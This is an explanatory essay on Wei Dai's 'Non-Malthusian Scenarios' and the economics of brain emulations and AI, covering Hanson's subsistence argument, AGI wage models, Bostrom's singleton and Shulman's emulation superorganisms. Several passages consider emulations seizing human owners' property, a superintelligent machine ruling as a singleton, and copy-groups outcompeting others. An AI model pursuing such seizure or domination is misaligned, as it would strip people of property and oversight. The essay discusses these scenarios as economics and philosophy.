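# Wei Dai's "Non-Malthusian Scenarios" and the economics of AI and brain emulation

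## Hanson's argument for subsistence incomes and Dai's six conditions

*Non-Malthusian Scenarios* is a short post by Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money and decision theory. It appeared on 26 September 2009 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the long-term future (GreaterWrong 2009). Dai was replying to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who had argued on his blog Overcoming Bias that the average standard of living will probably be close to subsistence in the long run. Dai listed six ways humanity might avoid that future.

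Subsistence is the income at which people can just support themselves and replace their numbers. The idea that populations tend towards it goes back to Thomas Robert Malthus's *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), as the history blog ACOUP recounts in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025). When income rises above subsistence, more children survive, the same output is shared among more people, and income falls back. The result is a Malthusian equilibrium, in which typical income is close to subsistence. Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that until a few centuries ago the economy grew much more slowly than population could have, so population stayed near its sustainable maximum, as it does in most animal species. Since then, output has grown faster than population, and incomes have risen.

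In a passage that his colleague Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib (2009), Hanson wrote that incomes must eventually fall, either because economic growth drops below feasible population growth or because "we may learn to make people much faster (as in brain ems)". An emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would and can be copied. Dai's list concerns people in general and mentions neither emulations nor AI. When defending one of the six conditions in the comments, Dai said that it assumed a future without uploaded minds. *Malthusian Scenarios*, a wiki entry by Trenor, joaolkf and Sotala, lists Dai's post and makes the link to uploads explicit. The entry was last edited in September 2012, which may be why some readers date the post to that year.

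Dai's reason for making the list had little to do with population. Predicting the far future is very difficult, Dai wrote, and anyone who finds an outcome inevitable should list the ways it could fail, ask whether every one of them really has a low probability, and then ask what is missing from the list. A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a forecast can fail in six independent ways, each with a probability of one in ten. The chance that it survives all six is $0.9^6$, about 53%, although each objection looked weak when taken singly. (The numbers are only for illustration. Dai gave none, and the six conditions are unlikely to be independent.)

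Dai said the point was that Hanson might be too confident, not that the future would be rich. When a commenter asked why "very rich" should be a safer forecast than "very poor", Dai agreed that to a first approximation it was equally hard to be confident in either. Hanson answered that he was making best estimates and claimed nothing like 99.9% certainty, but neither he nor Dai stated the probability they disagreed about.

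### From heritable fertility to subsistence

Hanson gave the population half of his argument in *Future Fertility*, on Overcoming Bias. He began with the demographic transition, in which birth rates fall, often below replacement, when nations get rich. If our ancestors had repeatedly lived through long booms, evolution would have favoured those who used the booms to breed. Hanson therefore saw the transition as a mistake, in which people respond to a new situation with instincts suited to some ancient one where having fewer children made sense. He expected selection to correct it.

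1. Fertility varies, and part of the variation is heritable: a tendency to have more or fewer offspring passes to descendants through genes or culture, and one day perhaps through computer files.
2. Society stays competitive and without strong central coordination, so enough people remain free to choose how many children to have, at near the real cost of having them.
3. Over a thousand to a million years, a substantial fraction of the population therefore comes to have a heritable inclination to double its numbers at least every century.
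4. Total output eventually doubles less often than once a century.
5. Income per head then falls, and the only fundamental floor is subsistence, because people cannot have children they cannot afford.

Even a very small fast-growing group can eventually make a whole population grow fast. If a group makes up 1% of a population and doubles every century while everyone else's numbers hold steady, it outnumbers the rest after seven centuries. A group that starts as one person in a million takes about twenty centuries, which is still short on Hanson's timescale. He named Hutterites, Hmong and Mormons as groups whose share of the population was already rising slowly.

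The arithmetic works only if children keep their parents' trait. A group that doubles by birth but loses half its children to the surrounding culture does not grow. Hanson conceded that any particular group might fragment or assimilate, and that regions or nations might limit fertility by force for a time. But he argued that if any group keeps both its children and its habits, that group will supply the future population. The phrase about real cost also matters, because a state that taxed births heavily enough, everywhere and for long enough, would remove the freedom on which the argument depends.

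Hanson asked whether anyone doubted that selection for maximum sustainable population was the main reason humans stayed near subsistence for a million years, until about 1800. The commenter taw did, arguing under Dai's post that few historical societies were close to their Malthusian bounds. Taw cited medieval Europe, where land lay unused for centuries after the fall of Rome and living standards then rose while the population roughly doubled. Another commenter replied that raiders had made much of that land unsafe to farm, and that the famine of 1315 to 1317 suggests the food supply was precarious even at the end of the good years. Hanson answered that income per head grew at a rate close to zero over a million years, as Malthusian theory predicts.

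That answer is weaker than it looks, because a flat line shows that income had no upward trend but not how high it was. If war or the expense of settling new land held population down, income could have been flat and still well above subsistence, which is roughly what taw proposed. The long record is evidence against steadily rising incomes before the industrial era, but it is weaker evidence that people lived at subsistence.

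### Why output cannot keep up

The other half of the argument is a calculation about atoms from Hanson (2009), *Limits to growth*, which he posted on 22 September, four days before Dai's list. He took a world of about ten billion people whose economy doubles roughly every fifteen years and projected its growth over ten thousand years, which gives 667 doublings. A factor of ten takes about 3.3 doublings, so output grows by a factor of roughly $10^{200}$.

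Against this Hanson set the matter available. The solar system has about $10^{57}$ atoms and the galaxy about $10^{70}$, and the galaxy holds most of the mass within a million light years. Measured in people living at today's standard, the economy that each atom would have to support is

$$\frac{10^{10}\times 10^{200}}{10^{70}} = 10^{140}.$$

The result hardly depends on the exact inputs. At fifteen years per doubling, every extra factor of ten in what an atom can support allows fifty more years of growth. If Hanson had set the ceiling too low by a factor of $10^{100}$, growth could continue for another five thousand years before stopping. Later writers have reached the same result with different dates. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) calculated that three thousand years of current growth would require one person's economy per atom in the galaxy. Cold Takes' *This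 Can't Go On* assumed a slower 2% a year and found an economy $3\times10^{70}$ times today's after 8,200 years, or about three of today's world economies per atom.

Step 4 requires output to double less than once a *century*, so ruling out fifteen-year doublings is not enough. In *Limits To Growth*, Hanson therefore also considered one doubling per century. At that rate, output would grow by a factor of about $10^{3010}$ in a million years, which works out at $10^{2950}$ people per atom. He concluded that economic growth must fall below feasible population growth within the next million years.

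Expanding through space cannot sustain exponential growth in resources, because nothing travels faster than light. After $t$ years, a civilisation can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of $t$ light years, whose volume is proportional to $t^3$. If matter is spread evenly, the resources within that sphere grow by $3/t$ a year, which is 3% after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.03% after ten thousand. A population that doubles every century grows by about 0.7% a year. After about 430 years, it grows faster than the resources do, and each person's share of matter shrinks. Tim Tyler noted in a comment on a post by Caplan that spatial resources grow at most as the cube of time.

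Each atom might still yield ever more value, with a few people becoming fantastically rich instead of many people living modestly. Hanson tried to show how strange this would be by imagining a gamble offered to someone at subsistence whose satisfaction rises with the square root of income. If subsistence is worth 1 unit to this person, today's average income, which Hanson put at about twenty times subsistence, is worth 4.5 units, and an income $10^{140}$ times subsistence is worth $10^{70}$. The person should therefore turn down today's average income for the chance to roll 69 ten-sided dice and collect the larger income only if every one comes up 1. Hanson thought no experience could be worth that to creatures like us.

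This is the least certain part of the calculation because the limit lies in human psychology, and Hanson allowed that one could perhaps design creatures with such values. Caplan had asked why growth could not continue inside virtual reality, and he returned to the question in Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009) with the example of a lone person who is a god in a simulation. Dai pointed out that Hanson had once written "I know of no law limiting economic value per atom". Hanson replied that he could not prove that future physics would set such a limit, but could use today's physics to estimate one.

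### The six conditions

Others joined the discussion that same week. Unenumerated's *Staving Off Cosmic Malthus* (2009), for instance, noted that culture might keep evolving faster than genes and so keep overcoming genetic adaptations. It then gave a possible rebuttal, that units of culture also compete in a Darwinian way. Dai took some of the conditions from comments on Overcoming Bias and from Hanson's own posts, and added the others himself. The fifth condition refers to memes, which are ideas or practices that spread from person to person by imitation.

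| Condition | How it would keep incomes above subsistence | Premise of Hanson's that it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | A world government or superpower imposes population control everywhere | People stay free to choose their fertility |
| Strong Security | Nations, communities or even families limit their own numbers and keep out invaders and immigrants | Fast-growing groups can take over the places of slow-growing ones |
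| Non-Human Capital | Nations that spend too much on raising people and too little on machines lose power, then change course or fall to stronger ones | Competition favours the groups that multiply fastest |
| Unlimited Growth | Unknown physics, or the nature of value, lets the economy grow for ever | Output must eventually grow more slowly than population can |
| Selfish Memes | Ideas that lead people to spend on spreading them, and not on children, keep the upper hand over genes that resist them | Selection ends in a heritable inclination to high fertility |
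| Disease, Warfare, Natural Disasters, Aliens, Keeper of the Simulation | Recurring disasters hold population down | Population has time to catch up with output |

Only Unlimited Growth conflicts with the atom calculation. The other five conditions are consistent with it, but describe ways that free reproduction might not lead to a population that fills the available room.

### Which income, and how poor is subsistence?

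Dai wrote about the *average* standard of living, but Hanson wrote in his first comment under the post that his own claims were mostly about median income, the income of the person in the middle of the distribution. He put today's median at 5 to 10 times subsistence and today's mean at about 20 times. At subsistence, the person in the middle would have lost 80 to 90% of their income. If output stayed flat, population doubled every century and everyone's income shrank in the same proportion, the median would fall to subsistence in roughly 230 to 330 years.

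Hanson said he chose the median because theory makes clearer predictions about medians than about means. Dai thought this looked like a bias. He argued that people who care about average income should discuss that, and not switch to the median because it is easier to predict. In Dai's example, one individual has half of the world's income and everyone else lives at subsistence. That individual could single-handedly preserve much of nature, so Hanson's separate forecast that nature is doomed would be wrong even though his forecast about the median came true.

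Dai's example is a good one, though it raises mean income less than one might expect. If everyone else is at subsistence and one person's income equals all of theirs combined, mean income is only twice subsistence, a tenth of Hanson's figure for today. To keep the mean at 20 times subsistence with nearly everyone at subsistence, the rich would need about 95% of all income. The example shows that a world with a terrible median income can still contain enormous discretionary wealth, and that what happens to forests, or to anything else a rich minority might care about, depends on who holds that wealth.

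Some commenters doubted that income "per head" would mean much in the distant future. They suggested that minds might merge, or that workers might become parts of larger individuals and have no desires of their own. Hanson replied that very poor people remain very poor however they are grouped. His reply holds as long as the parts are people. If the workers have no wants, or are machines that nobody counts as people, they aren't included in the head count and income per head goes up.

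In *Good News About Subsistence*, on Econlib, Caplan accepted Hanson's conclusion for flesh-and-blood lives but thought the word "subsistence" made it sound grimmer than it was. He argued that even if endless doubling must eventually lower incomes, a vastly larger population might not. Someone could have said "it has to stop sometime" when there were ten thousand humans, and population and income have since risen together. He added that parents could keep their descendants rich by having fewer children and leaving them capital and land, which gain value as population rises. Those descendants would be increasingly outnumbered but would not die out. One reader replied that a poor majority would eventually vote to share the wealth.

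Caplan's most interesting point is that children may be expensive in the equilibrium Hanson describes while other things are very cheap. The average person can afford only enough children to replace the population, but anyone willing to forgo a child could, in Caplan's words, "consume a massive bundle of fun stuff instead", such as entertainment, art and science. On this reading, our descendants are poor because they care more about children than we do and choose to spend their income on them. This is less comforting if nearly all of a subsistence budget goes on the person's own food and shelter, because giving up a child would then free very little money.

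Dai also approached the question through status signalling. Another commenter had guessed that Hanson's median person would spend almost all the proceeds of whatever capital they owned on reproduction and very little on plasma televisions. Dai replied that a plasma television also signals wealth, which helps to attract a mate and raises social standing, and so helps reproduction. Hanson granted that some signalling would be part of a subsistence lifestyle but did not expect it to take 99% of spending. Dai then suggested "equilibrium lifestyle" as a better phrase and asked how sure Hanson was that no equilibrium existed in which signalling took more than half of spending. Hanson did not answer in the thread.

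His argument allows for spending on display. Selection removes spending that lowers the number of surviving descendants. If people who skimp on display fail to find partners, display is a cost of having children and belongs in the subsistence budget along with food. A population could then be at its Malthusian limit, unable to grow, and still own many televisions. It is less clear that the televisions would make anyone better off, since people buy status goods to have more than their neighbours, and the neighbours would be buying them too.

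## How copyable minds change the argument

Raising a person takes about twenty years, so the selection for fertility in Hanson's 2009 argument takes at least a thousand years. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) describes a much faster route to subsistence. It assumes that researchers learn to model small units of the brain, and so to run a whole brain on a computer, before they learn to write human-level AI from scratch. An emulation of a skilled worker, and every copy of it, would have that worker's skills from its first day.

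### From one trained worker to a crowded labour market

Hanson's example is an emulated contract lawyer who is neutral about having more people like herself around. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages cover some minimum standard of living. The copy can even borrow the price of its computer and repay the loan from its earnings.

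As long as contract lawyers earn more than this minimum plus the loan payments, another copy is worth making. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage, until the wage is close to the lowest that even one competent emulated lawyer will accept. Many of the original lawyers lose their jobs, even though there are more lawyers than before, because a large fraction of the lawyers are now copies of one woman. The same happens more slowly in trades where no emulation has experience, because the copies must also borrow to pay for training.

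Hanson conceded that few people who would make productive emulations would work for bare subsistence. But a few are enough, because lenders would seek them out as the borrowers most likely to repay, and a copy shares its original's values far more reliably than a child shares its parents'. These people could be copied as fast as factories can build computers, so the argument no longer needs the slow step from 2009, in which a taste for large families spreads over generations of births.

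Hanson expected selection to favour the lineages of copies that earned the best long-run return on their investments, including investments in skills and leisure, so he did not expect emulations to become as poor as possible. A lineage that copied itself recklessly would grow at first but later fall behind the others.

Total wealth would rise while wages fell. In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson explained that factories can make machines quickly but cannot make people, and that a worker with 1,000 machines is not much more productive than one with 500. If factories could make workers too, the economy might double every month or week instead of every fifteen years. Hanson settled on a doubling time of one month in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about the society emulations would form. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of it gives the example of Google filling a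 thousand programming jobs with copies of one very good programmer, each of whom earns just enough to rent the hardware she runs on.

If the economy doubled every month, the 667 doublings that Hanson spread over ten thousand years in his calculation about atoms would take 56 years. Even growth this fast would not protect wages, because the number of workers could grow just as fast. With emulations, incomes can therefore fall while the economy is growing rapidly, whereas in the 2009 argument they fall only after growth has slowed.

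### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. An island has 100 workers and a fixed amount of land. Output rises with the square root of the number of workers, so four times as many workers produce twice as much. Each worker earns what one more worker would add to output, so wages total half of output and landowners receive the other half as rent. Emulations work exactly as well as people, and anyone may run another copy whenever the wage exceeds the yearly cost of its hardware and power. That cost starts at $100,000 and falls to $1,000.

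| Running cost and wage (dollars a year) | Workers | Total output (dollars) | Income from 1% of the land (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 20 million | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 200 million | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 2 billion | 10 million |

The wage falls by a factor of a hundred while output and rents rise by the same factor. If food and shelter cost a human 15,000 dollars a year, a landless human could no longer live on wages by the second row. But a human who owns 1% of the land, an equal share among the original hundred, goes from 200,000 dollars in wages and rent to just over 10 million. Someone with a hundredth of that share gets 101,000 dollars both before and after.

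People who own something the copies need can therefore have incomes above subsistence even when wages are not. In 1994 Hanson advised people to diversify early into shares and real estate, if possible by selling part of their future wages. Land is the safest holding in the example because nobody can make more of it. Computers would earn high returns while factories could not meet demand, but competition among the factories would eventually lower the rent on a computer to the cost of making it.

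The right to copy a particular mind could also be valuable. Suppose only one mind can do the island's work, and its owner limits the number of copies. If each copy costs 1,000 dollars to run, the owner profits most by charging a wage of 2,000 dollars. Compared with competition, a quarter as many copies run and output is half as large, and the owner collects 250 million dollars a year. Hanson expected some families of copies to centralise their decisions about copying for this purpose. He compared emulations to software that sells well above the cost of one more copy so that its makers can recover their development costs.

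Competition from other minds limits how far a mind's wage can exceed its running cost. If a second mind does 80% as much work for the same running cost of 1,000 dollars, employers will pay no more than 1,250 dollars for the first. Hanson's answer was that wages fall once there are too many willing emulations to collude to keep pay high. A scarce design can hold its wage above running cost while it stays well ahead of the alternatives, but the wage still falls as computers get cheaper. The margin goes to whoever controls the copying, which may not be the copy itself.

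### Bostrom's multipolar outcome

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached similar economic conclusions in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014). The chapter considers a multipolar future, in which several powers compete and none can impose rules on all the others. According to *Superintelligence 17*, part of a LessWrong reading group's guide to the book, Bostrom assumed cheap substitutes for human workers, rapid adoption, little regulation and secure property rights. Human wages then fall to about the price of the substitutes, possibly below what a human needs to live. Capital earns all the income, which is enormous. Humans who own capital become very rich, and a small fraction of that wealth, through charity or redistribution, could support the rest.

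Bostrom also expected Malthusian population growth among digital minds. If every new mind draws on a common pool of resources when created, the lineages that reproduce most take the most, and the population grows until resources run short. This would eventually happen with humans alone, but programs reproduce far faster. The remedy in the summary is for parents to provide for their offspring from their own wealth, so that a growing lineage divides only what it already owns.

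That rule protects restrained families but does not necessarily raise the median income. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, the next part of the guide, one reader proposed giving each lineage a fixed vote and basic income, however many copies it contained. Another replied that most individuals would probably still belong to the crowded lineages, where each would have very little.

Biological humans might be poor too. Bostrom imagined most of them as "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings", unable to afford the anti-ageing medicine and other marvels around them. The guide's author thought this unlikely if people hold some investments, protect them from theft and do not have too many children. The old argument about fertility still applies to owners, at roughly its old pace. On the island, if the descendants of someone with 1% of the land double in number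 every century and divide the land equally, each one's income falls to 15,000 dollars a year after about 950 years.

Bostrom suggested that the workers' lives might resemble slavery even if nobody legally owned them. Employers would often find it convenient to make a copy for one task and then switch it off. He left open whether the workers would be happy. Selection might favour minds that enjoy work and like such a life, and emulations would escape injury, but happiness would persist under competition only if it raised a worker's output or at least didn't lower it. In the long run, minds might outsource so much of their thinking that they stopped being distinct individuals, and they might even lose consciousness.

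Hanson and Bostrom agree on the wage, the population growth and the wealth of early owners, but disagree about how good the result would be. Hanson has urged people to study the lives of their strange descendants closely before disowning them, and has pointed out that such a future could contain far more creatures who consider their lives worth living. Bostrom worries that evolution does not tend to preserve what is good, so competition could remove the things that make those lives worth having. Hanson's case is stronger for the early period, when the workers still have human minds and remember human lives. It weakens as selection and editing change those minds, and Hanson said in 1994 that it was hard to project beyond the time when people could substantially modify emulated brains.

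### Caplan against *The Age of Em*

Caplan reviewed Hanson's *The Age of Em* on Econlib in 2016. Among other things, he complained that it said almost nothing about biological humans, who by Hanson's own account would become fabulously wealthy and remain in charge. Caplan thought emulations would dominate these humans no more than a company's workers dominate its shareholders. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that very little happens to biological humans in an era that lasts a year or two for them.

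Caplan's sharpest economic objection was to the monthly doubling of world output. He wrote that zoning alone could prevent it, as could shortages of natural resources or any crucial task that emulations did badly. Hanson answered that the same reasoning could have ruled out the jumps in growth from farming and industry. Caplan replied (Econlib, 2016) that monthly doubling means overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, and that a one-in-a-million chance of it would be generous even if emulations existed.

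Caplan may well be right about the speed, but the wage argument does not depend on speed. If bottlenecks slow the building of computers, the population of copies grows more slowly and wages take longer to fall. If bottlenecks limit land and materials while computers stay cheap, wages fall further, because more workers share the same scarce inputs.

Caplan and Hanson also disagreed about coercion. Caplan asked why the creators of emulations would not motivate them with pain and threats of death. Hanson said that, according to research on motivation, such threats are useful only for routine physical work, and that the most productive people alive do not work out of fear. Caplan responded that this research covers workers who are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists were not free to quit and still produced a bomb quickly. He added that fear works best when masters can measure what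 each worker is capable of, which would be easy with a million copies of the same person.

Caplan thought employers would copy the most docile, "robot-like" people, who would own nothing. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson described challenging him to check five random pages of the book. Caplan judged them about 80% wrong. By Hanson's count, Caplan disagreed in 12 of 19 usable judgements, half of which came from the assumption of docility. Whether emulations are docile matters a great deal for how they would live, but much less for the fall to subsistence, because an owner of slaves still has to pay their running costs and, if forced to compete, will add more slaves until their work is worth little more than those costs.

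Caplan's last objection is that the human owners could lose their property to the emulations. He supposed that each generation of emulations has a 0.5% chance of seizing it. Emulations would live through millennia in one human year, so about a hundred generations would pass and the yearly risk would be around 40%. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee. He hoped emulations might leave human property alone because they would depend on the same laws and financial institutions as humans, much as workers today do not rob retirees. Caplan himself expected docile emulations to pose no serious threat, but his arithmetic shows that the owners' income in the island example depends on their property rights being secure.

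### When AI comes first

Hanson assumed that brain emulation would reach the labour market before AI, but AI arrived first. Like emulations, AI models are cheap to copy. Once a developer has trained a model, running another copy costs only hardware and electricity. But the lawyer in Hanson's example consents to being copied, and her copy earns a wage and repays a loan, whereas present AI models don't consent, earn wages or repay loans. Their owner decides how many copies to run, and adds another when customers will pay more than it costs. Competition between developers pushes the price of the work towards the cost of running the model, though a developer with a clearly better model can charge more.

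In the comments on Caplan's posts, Bill Woolsey asked why anyone would want so many emulations, since they are not a by-product of something pleasant like sex. In Hanson's account, investors will fund extra copies as long as they expect each one to pay for itself, even if nobody wants a large population. Investors would have the same motive to copy AI. In *The behavioral economics of strong AI*, Eli Dourado doubted that customers would choose minds with moral claims on them if AI tools without feelings could do the job.

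Whether the result is a Malthusian equilibrium depends on who counts as a person. Suppose the island's hundred humans own all the land. In the last row of the table, if the copies count as people, the median income is 1,000 dollars and the mean is 2,000. If only the humans count, the mean is about 10 million. Caplan does not think robots can be conscious, whereas *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper on Bostrom's website, assumes that digital minds could have moral status at least equal to that of humans. Political convenience may also influence who is counted. One participant in the reading group noted that it would be hard to maintain universal voting, free reproduction and elections that nobody can buy once minds can copy themselves for money. Another expected people to avoid this problem by refusing to call such minds persons.

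### Models of human wages under full automation

Economists have recently modelled what happens to human pay when machines can do all work. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by the research group Epoch AI, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can substitute for human workers in every task. Barnett began with a standard production function,

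$$Y = A L^a K^b,$$

where $Y$ is output, $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is labour and $K$ is physical capital such as factories and roads. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output added by one more unit of labour, $aAL^{a-1}K^b$. With $a$ below 1, adding workers lowers the wage unless capital or technology grows enough to compensate. Deploying AGI is like adding a huge number of workers, and their hardware may be much quicker to expand than, say, the American railway network.

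AGI would also help to build capital and improve technology, so Barnett's long-run argument relies on land and other inputs that investment cannot increase. These fixed inputs make $a+b$ less than 1, so the wage falls even when labour and capital double together. If $a+b$ is 0.9, each joint doubling cuts the wage by about 7%, and thirty doublings reduce it to an eighth of its original level. Better technology could offset this fall, but Barnett argued, as Hanson had, that physical limits would eventually stop technology from improving. Wages would then fall to the cost of sustaining the cheapest worker. In a purely human economy, starvation stops the fall at human subsistence, but with AGI the floor is the energy cost of running a machine, which could be lower.

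Barnett guessed that there was a one-in-three chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. Even so, Barnett was broadly optimistic about welfare, because people could live on investments, state support or charity instead of wages. Barnett answered the common reply that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something by arguing that this guarantees gains from trade but not any minimum level of wages.

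Philip Trammell, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, argued that many people reach the pessimistic conclusion without noticing what it requires. Suppose machines substitute perfectly for labour and doubling all inputs doubles output. Then

$$Y = AK + BL,$$

where $A$ and $B$ now measure the productivity of capital and labour. The wage is simply $B$, however many robots there are. A robot may do a person's job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, but a kilowatt-hour is now worth a great deal. If people and machines still complement each other a little, more machines can even raise wages. In a model with one kind of capital, Trammell found that wages reliably fall only if machines are very close substitutes and some fixed resource causes crowding. Natural resources receive a small share of income today, so Trammell considered that crowding weak near current conditions.

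Trammell identified another way wages could fall, which is that people lose access to tools. Suppose capital can either work alone, with productivity $A$, or assist people. As $A$ rises, investors move capital away from people until it earns the same return in both uses. If capital and labour have equal weight in the human sector, the wage is $B/(4A)$, so each doubling of $A$ halves it unless $B$ rises too. *Wages under superintelligence* similarly concludes that workers are priced out of capital markets and left with only what they can earn without tools.

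A commenter, apparently Barnett, replied that Trammell's conditions were almost the same as Barnett's, and that the two disagreed mainly about how plausible those conditions were. For the next few decades, the answer depends on whether new technology raises people's productivity as fast as that of machines working without them, and none of these models can determine whether it will. Barnett's case is stronger over the very long run, when physical limits on technology take hold.

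In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo assumed that computing power grows without limit, that doubling all inputs doubles output, and that a finite amount of computing can reproduce any kind of work. AI then takes on all the work that would otherwise hold back growth, although people may keep some inessential tasks. No worker can earn more than the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Average wages still end up higher than before AGI, because computing remains valuable, but they stop rising with output and labour's share of income tends to zero. Restrepo estimated that a human brain can perform up to $10^{18}$ operations a second, so ten billion brains could perform up to $10^{28}$, compared with a possible $10^{54}$ for all the world's computers in the long run.

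Preferences for human workers could slow this down. *What will remain for people to do* notes that some customers want a human to do the work, and that people believe a human should make some moral decisions. Restrepo answered that enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human touch, as with an AI therapist that is always available and never tires. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* also concludes that labour's share will probably approach zero eventually, but takes no position on whether wages will rise in absolute terms.

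In the island example, even a hundredth of an equal share of the land was enough to make up for lost wages, but many people own nothing comparable. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) considered a future in which machines make human expertise economically worthless. They saw the central challenge as keeping democracy stable without a labour market that gives most adults significant earning power.

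## Population limits under one world authority or many secure communities

Two of Dai's conditions would limit population by political means. Singleton would do so through one world authority, and Strong Security through many communities that can defend themselves.

Bostrom coined the term singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world government, a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes unnoticed, or a moral code whose followers favour one another so consistently that everyone else has an incentive to join. But a government of the whole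 Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

This definition covers more arrangements than Dai's condition, including many that nobody would call a government or superpower, but unlike his condition, it does not require a population policy. A singleton that let its subjects multiply freely would end up ruling a Malthusian world.

### Why Bostrom thought only a singleton would do

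*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) argues that selection might remove the things people value, and that only a singleton could then stop it. Bostrom imagined emulations that hire specialised software to do their arithmetic, then to do their writing, and then to make the decisions about their own lives. Emulations that kept doing these things for themselves would enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they would be less efficient and would lose out to the others over time. Dai and Hanson are among those Bostrom thanked for comments on the paper.

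If this goes far enough, no complete mind is left. The economy might be enormously rich and contain structures more intricate than any brain, yet nothing in it would be conscious or have welfare. Bostrom called this an "uninhabited society". In a milder version, the workers stay conscious but selection favours those who do nothing except drab, repetitive work. Bostrom doubted that music and jokes would survive as displays of ability, like the peacock's tail, because copies reproduce without courtship and an auditor who can inspect a mind directly doesn't need displays.

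Bostrom needed a singleton to do more than Dai did. A population cap can keep existing minds from becoming poor, but it doesn't stop them from replacing themselves piece by piece with unconscious software. If they all did so, the society would be uninhabited, and income per head could not describe it.

Bostrom considered two remedies. The first is to prevent agents that give up consciousness and leisure from arising. Careful checking could make copying errors negligible, but new kinds of mind would still appear through learning and the recombination of parts. Some people alive today would also happily copy themselves and forgo leisure to have more descendants. The second remedy is to change incentives, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising complete, conscious minds. Bostrom preferred this to a ban because it would let outsourcing continue where it is most useful.

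A single country could adopt such taxes, but they would lower its output, and countries without them would outgrow it. Selection would then act between countries instead of within them. The country might even drop the taxes once it saw that it was going to lose. A singleton has no competitors, so it can accept lower output. The same reasoning applies to a population cap if large numbers make a nation powerful, but under Dai's Non-Human Capital condition they do not.

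### Would the cap have to last for ever?

In the comments on *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, one reader objected that a singleton would have to be stable essentially forever. The reader thought no human government could manage that, so the singleton would have to be an AI. Dai disagreed, arguing that a singleton could come to power, genetically engineer a fertility cap into humanity and then fall. He accepted that people would probably evolve around the cap in the long run, but said another singleton could arise in the meantime and "reset the clock".

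The interval between renewals of the cap could be long. Suppose a single couple in a world of ten billion escapes the cap and their descendants double every century. The descendants would need about 3,200 years to equal everyone else in number. Hanson's forecast reaches up to a million years ahead, which would take around 300 renewals. If each had a 99% chance of coming in time, the chance that all of them did would be roughly 5%. But a late singleton could still bring numbers down again, so a missed renewal would mean temporary rather than permanent poverty.

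If population limits lapsed, there would be much less time to restore them for emulations than for biological humans. Someone could remove a limit on copying by editing software, and two unrestricted copies that doubled every month would match ten billion others in under three years. A succession of governments might manage to limit births, but it probably couldn't limit copying unless each government took over almost as soon as the last one fell.

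The commenter Douglas_Knight pointed out that people would evolve around any particular mechanism, so a singleton would have to keep changing its methods. Another commenter, soreff, compared this with the way a body controls its own cells. Healthy cells stop dividing in response to signals, and the immune system kills most of the cells that don't. A society might likewise add layers of control faster than mutations for high fertility accumulate. The comparison offers only limited reassurance, because a body has to control its cells only for decades, and cancer is still common. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, added that the universe's usable energy appears to be limited, so selection may stop before it reaches its end point.

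### Hanson's doubts about a world government

The commenter matt wrote that Hanson hates the idea of a singleton and thinks it unlikely. Hanson has argued that the world may well try a world government soon, but that it would promise more than it could deliver. Outside threats often make nations feel united. A world government would face none, so it would inspire less loyalty and attract more local complaints. He expected the attempt to end badly, with many people vowing never to repeat it. He also saw a risk that a harmful world government would become permanent and have little interest in reforming itself.

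Bostrom accepted this last danger. When a country stagnates, others can overtake it, its people can leave, and more successful neighbours can serve as a model for reform, but a bad singleton would have no neighbours. *Singleton*, an essay on the risks and benefits of world government, similarly predicts that a single world government would reduce most of the largest risks to humanity, but counts a stable tyranny with mass surveillance as one of those risks. Bostrom replied that a good singleton could be a light structure that deliberately keeps many different societies within it. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

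Bostrom thinks surveillance and control over people's minds could make a singleton permanently stable. That would answer Hanson's first objection, that a world government would fall apart, but it would make his second objection worse, because the tools needed to maintain a population cap for a million years would also keep a tyranny in power for that long.

Distance also makes population limits harder to enforce. Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) argued that while the region around Earth is growing quickly, later and richer expeditions could overrun any colonists who broke the rules. Once that growth slows, threats from the centre cannot influence colonists with varied aims who are far enough away and still moving. Bostrom regarded enforcement across space as a technical problem. A singleton could delay colonisation until it knew how to send only colonists who wanted to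 obey its basic laws and would pass that desire on to their descendants. Even if such control is possible, the singleton has to form before the first uncontrolled ships leave.

### How emulations or AI could produce a singleton

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how competition itself might lead towards a singleton. Shulman's superorganism is a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. If an emulation works best when fresh and rested, a superorganism can save it in that state, start a copy for each short task and delete the copy when the task is done. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times over for tasks that take less than about an hour. The group could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies and keep only the most successful.

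Most emulations would object to deletion. But when wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for computers. A country that banned them would pay a price. If one economy doubled every four weeks and an equally large one every five, the first would be six times as large as the second after a year. (These figures are invented, but Shulman did expect doubling times of perhaps weeks.)

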